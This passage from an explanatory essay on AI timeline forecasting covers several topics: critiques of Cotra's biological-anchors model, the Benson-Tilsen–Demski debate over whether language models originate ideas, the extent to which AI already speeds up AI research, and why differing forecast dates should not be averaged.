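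Dividing out the algorithms leaves an expected growth of about 2.8-fold in computation itself, compared with an actual 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three-quarters of the error. To see what it does to a date, take a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range:

12 / log(3.6) ≈ 22 years, but 12 / log(10.7) ≈ 12 years

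With 2020 as the starting point, the gap closes in 2042 at the first growth rate and in 2032 at the second. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow.

Cotra had taken her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could not work on that goal as directly. Later research showed that the measured speed can differ tenfold between tasks. AlexNet's task was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for it, but plenty remained to be found for the hardest tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

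Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified a more general fault in Cotra's model, which used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges that would have shown how uncertain the date was. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander considers this a near success for Cotra's method, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced the date people now expect. But he is comparing one forecast with other forecasts. Nobody has yet built the system, so the most doubtful input, how much computation it needs, remains untested.

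The correction is also little help to an evolutionary search, because most of it consists of better ways to train neural networks. Later forecasters have tended to rely less on the anchor. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced the biological comparisons with his own estimates of the computation required.

### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

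Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects progress to depend more on ideas than on computation, and assumes that people will reach AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave a median date of about 2075 for AGI, with only a 3 to 10 per cent chance in the first 10 to 15 years. He would have put that chance lower if he had been more confident in his reasoning. His forecast has a long tail after 2075 because civilisation might collapse, the problem might be extremely hard, and there is a small chance that countries agree to hold off.

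In a written debate in 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimated that the work AI companies were then doing had less than a 4 per cent chance of leading to general intelligence by 2030. His opponent, the AI researcher Abram Demski, initially gave around a 50 per cent chance of a general intelligence that could rapidly improve itself without limit by 2029, but lowered this to about 30 per cent by the end of the debate. Demski acknowledged that his views were unstable. His median estimate was usually decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo.

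Their first disagreement is about whether current systems can originate ideas. For Benson-Tilsen, someone can originate an idea that other people already have. A child, for example, forms the concept of a chair largely unaided and only later attaches the word to it. He thinks language models mostly copy their concepts from human text. The text contains people's conclusions but very little of the thinking that led to them, such as false starts and abandoned half-formed ideas, so a model has little chance to learn how people reach those conclusions.

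Demski thinks the models are slightly creative and will become more so. He cites an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model was attaching a label to a concept it already had, which he considers the less important part. Demski also points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models on roughly the amount of language a person learns from. These models reached the level of GPT-2, so he doubts that needing so much data is a permanent weakness. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models.

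Neither experiment settles the matter, because they disagree about what would count as originating an idea. Demski worries that sceptics will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. Benson-Tilsen did, however, name some things that he thought language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those people invent;
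- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times would have been closer to what he meant).

The first is a demanding test. A system could prove a long list of theorems with existing concepts and still fail it.

They also disagree about whether AI has to be creative before it can speed up research. Demski thinks an uncreative system could help enough by finding every existing idea about AI and turning combinations of them into working code. He believes the field has many more ideas than it has had time to test, and gives the example of a professor whose design for a mind takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up research, but doubts it will make the research that matters more than about twice as fast. He thinks the necessary ideas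 are the kind most researchers never have, and that solving a problem three times as fast does not help if the companies are working on the wrong one.

Most of Demski's 30 per cent estimate depends on new methods rather than larger training runs. He estimated that the biggest runs would grow 568-fold by July 2030, but said that if nothing else changed, he would give no more than a 10 per cent chance of superhuman AI by then. He noted that companies had already made two large changes to how they train language models, first by using people's ratings of the answers and then, in 2024, by rewarding reasoning that led to answers a computer could check. At that pace, they would make only one or two more such changes before 2030, unless AI helped them to go faster.

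Demski also suspects that the choice of method matters little. His impression is that genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning, given similar ingenuity and computation. If so, open-ended search could have been the leading approach and might have produced similar dates. The AutoML-Zero experiments make this hard to believe, since the search tested trillions of programs to slightly outperform a simple type of network that people had used for decades. But far fewer people have worked on such searches than on deep learning, so no one has really made the comparison he has in mind.

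### When AI systems do the research

If a company's AI systems use a language model to propose changes to learning algorithms, then test the changes and keep the best, its research department becomes an outer search of the kind Clune described. A forecast based on larger training runs then includes a forecast of how well this search will work. The search would still not be open-ended as long as people chose the problems.

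AI companies already use their models for part of their AI research. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but has given no probability of meeting that target.

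Claude's 26 per cent share of research tasks could have a fairly small effect on the speed of research. If all tasks took equally long and had to be done one after another, and Claude did its share instantly, research would still take 74 per cent as long as before, which would make it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half of the time, and to make research ten times as fast, nine-tenths. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is well above 1.35. Either Claude also saves a lot of time on the tasks that people lead, or the two figures measure different things.

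The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will reach an earlier stage, which it calls the Automated Coder. At this stage, AI is so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation such a system needs. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them. A company could reach this stage while people still decided what to investigate, so reaching it would not settle the argument between Demski and Benson-Tilsen.

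According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once its time horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. A horizon of one working week would have to double 1.6 times to reach three weeks and 3.7 times to reach three months, which would take about 6 to 15 months at one doubling every four months. The wait could be much longer, because AI systems do worse on real research than on METR's tests, and the group warned that its threshold might correspond to a different number on METR's chart.

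*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the time. METR had not yet reported that AI tools slowed some programmers down. The AI Futures Project later judged that the speed-up took until late 2025 to reach the level the scenario had assumed for the start of that year. The group still saw significant progress over the year, but said that the speed-up was hard to measure and its absolute size very uncertain.

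The researchers Fortune interviewed disagreed about what comes next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have for years used each generation of models to help build the next, and that attempts to have models improve AI systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies are now much closer to such leaps. Anthropic's figures for AI's share of the work support his view, but they do not measure how original that work is.

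For the feedback to sustain itself, each improvement has to shorten the wait for the next, even as the easy improvements run out. A second acceleration would be better evidence of this than a single one, if it came from models built during the first and computation grew no faster than before. A single period of faster progress cannot show it, because the same thing would happen if AI removed some drudgery once and research then continued at the new, steady speed.

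Automated research might also favour the wrong improvements. Natural selection acted on how brains performed over whole lifetimes, whereas Benson-Tilsen points out that AI researchers test most ideas in small training runs made up of short tasks, and use large runs sparingly. This lets them learn much faster, and he expects people to need only about a millionth of the time evolution took. But if automation speeds up this process, it could quickly improve whatever shows up in short experiments and miss what makes a mind develop well over years.

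### Why the dates cannot be averaged

These forecasts predict different events, so they should not be combined into one date. Two people who agree about the future of AI could give dates a decade apart, because an Automated Coder might arrive years before a system that can do most intellectual work. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90 per cent of fields. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it will be less than a year, 50 per cent less than four years and 75 per cent less than ten.

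A more precise definition does not always make a forecast more useful. *Broad Timelines* considers the year in which AI could replace people in 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. That date depends heavily on the last few jobs, which people might reserve for humans because someone must be legally responsible or because they value a personal relationship. The date is therefore a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous or transform research.

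The forecasts also differ in whether they account for events that could disrupt AI research. Benson-Tilsen's includes the possibility of social collapse and a small chance of a coordinated delay. Cotra's 2020 model left out outside events that might halt research. One commenter on her update pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast based on normal progress would look badly wrong, even if its technical reasoning was sound.

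Readers can't treat several similar dates as independent confirmation. In 2022, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2052, the same as Cotra's, but forecasters there could have read her report. An earlier survey of 352 AI experts, which her report could not have influenced, gave a median of 2062 for AI that outperforms people at every task. Alexander found this agreement suspicious at the time because Cotra's inputs were so uncertain, and four years later he thought that dates in the 2050s were no longer plausible. The earlier dates that forecasters give today also share sources. *AI 2027* helped to persuade Demski, and both the AI Futures Project and many of its readers rely on METR's measurements.

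The average of two people's medians can be misleading even when they predict the same event, because a median leaves out how the chance changes over time. Averaging their probabilities for each year is reasonable, as with the unknown number of steps in Benson-Tilsen's model. Demski expects the chance per year to fall sharply after about 2030, because developers will run out of money and electricity for ever larger training runs. Benson-Tilsen expects it to be higher after the first 10 to 15 years than during them, because people will have had time to find the missing ideas. If there is still no general intelligence in 2031, Demski would have good reason to make his date decades later, whereas Benson-Tilsen would hardly need to change his.
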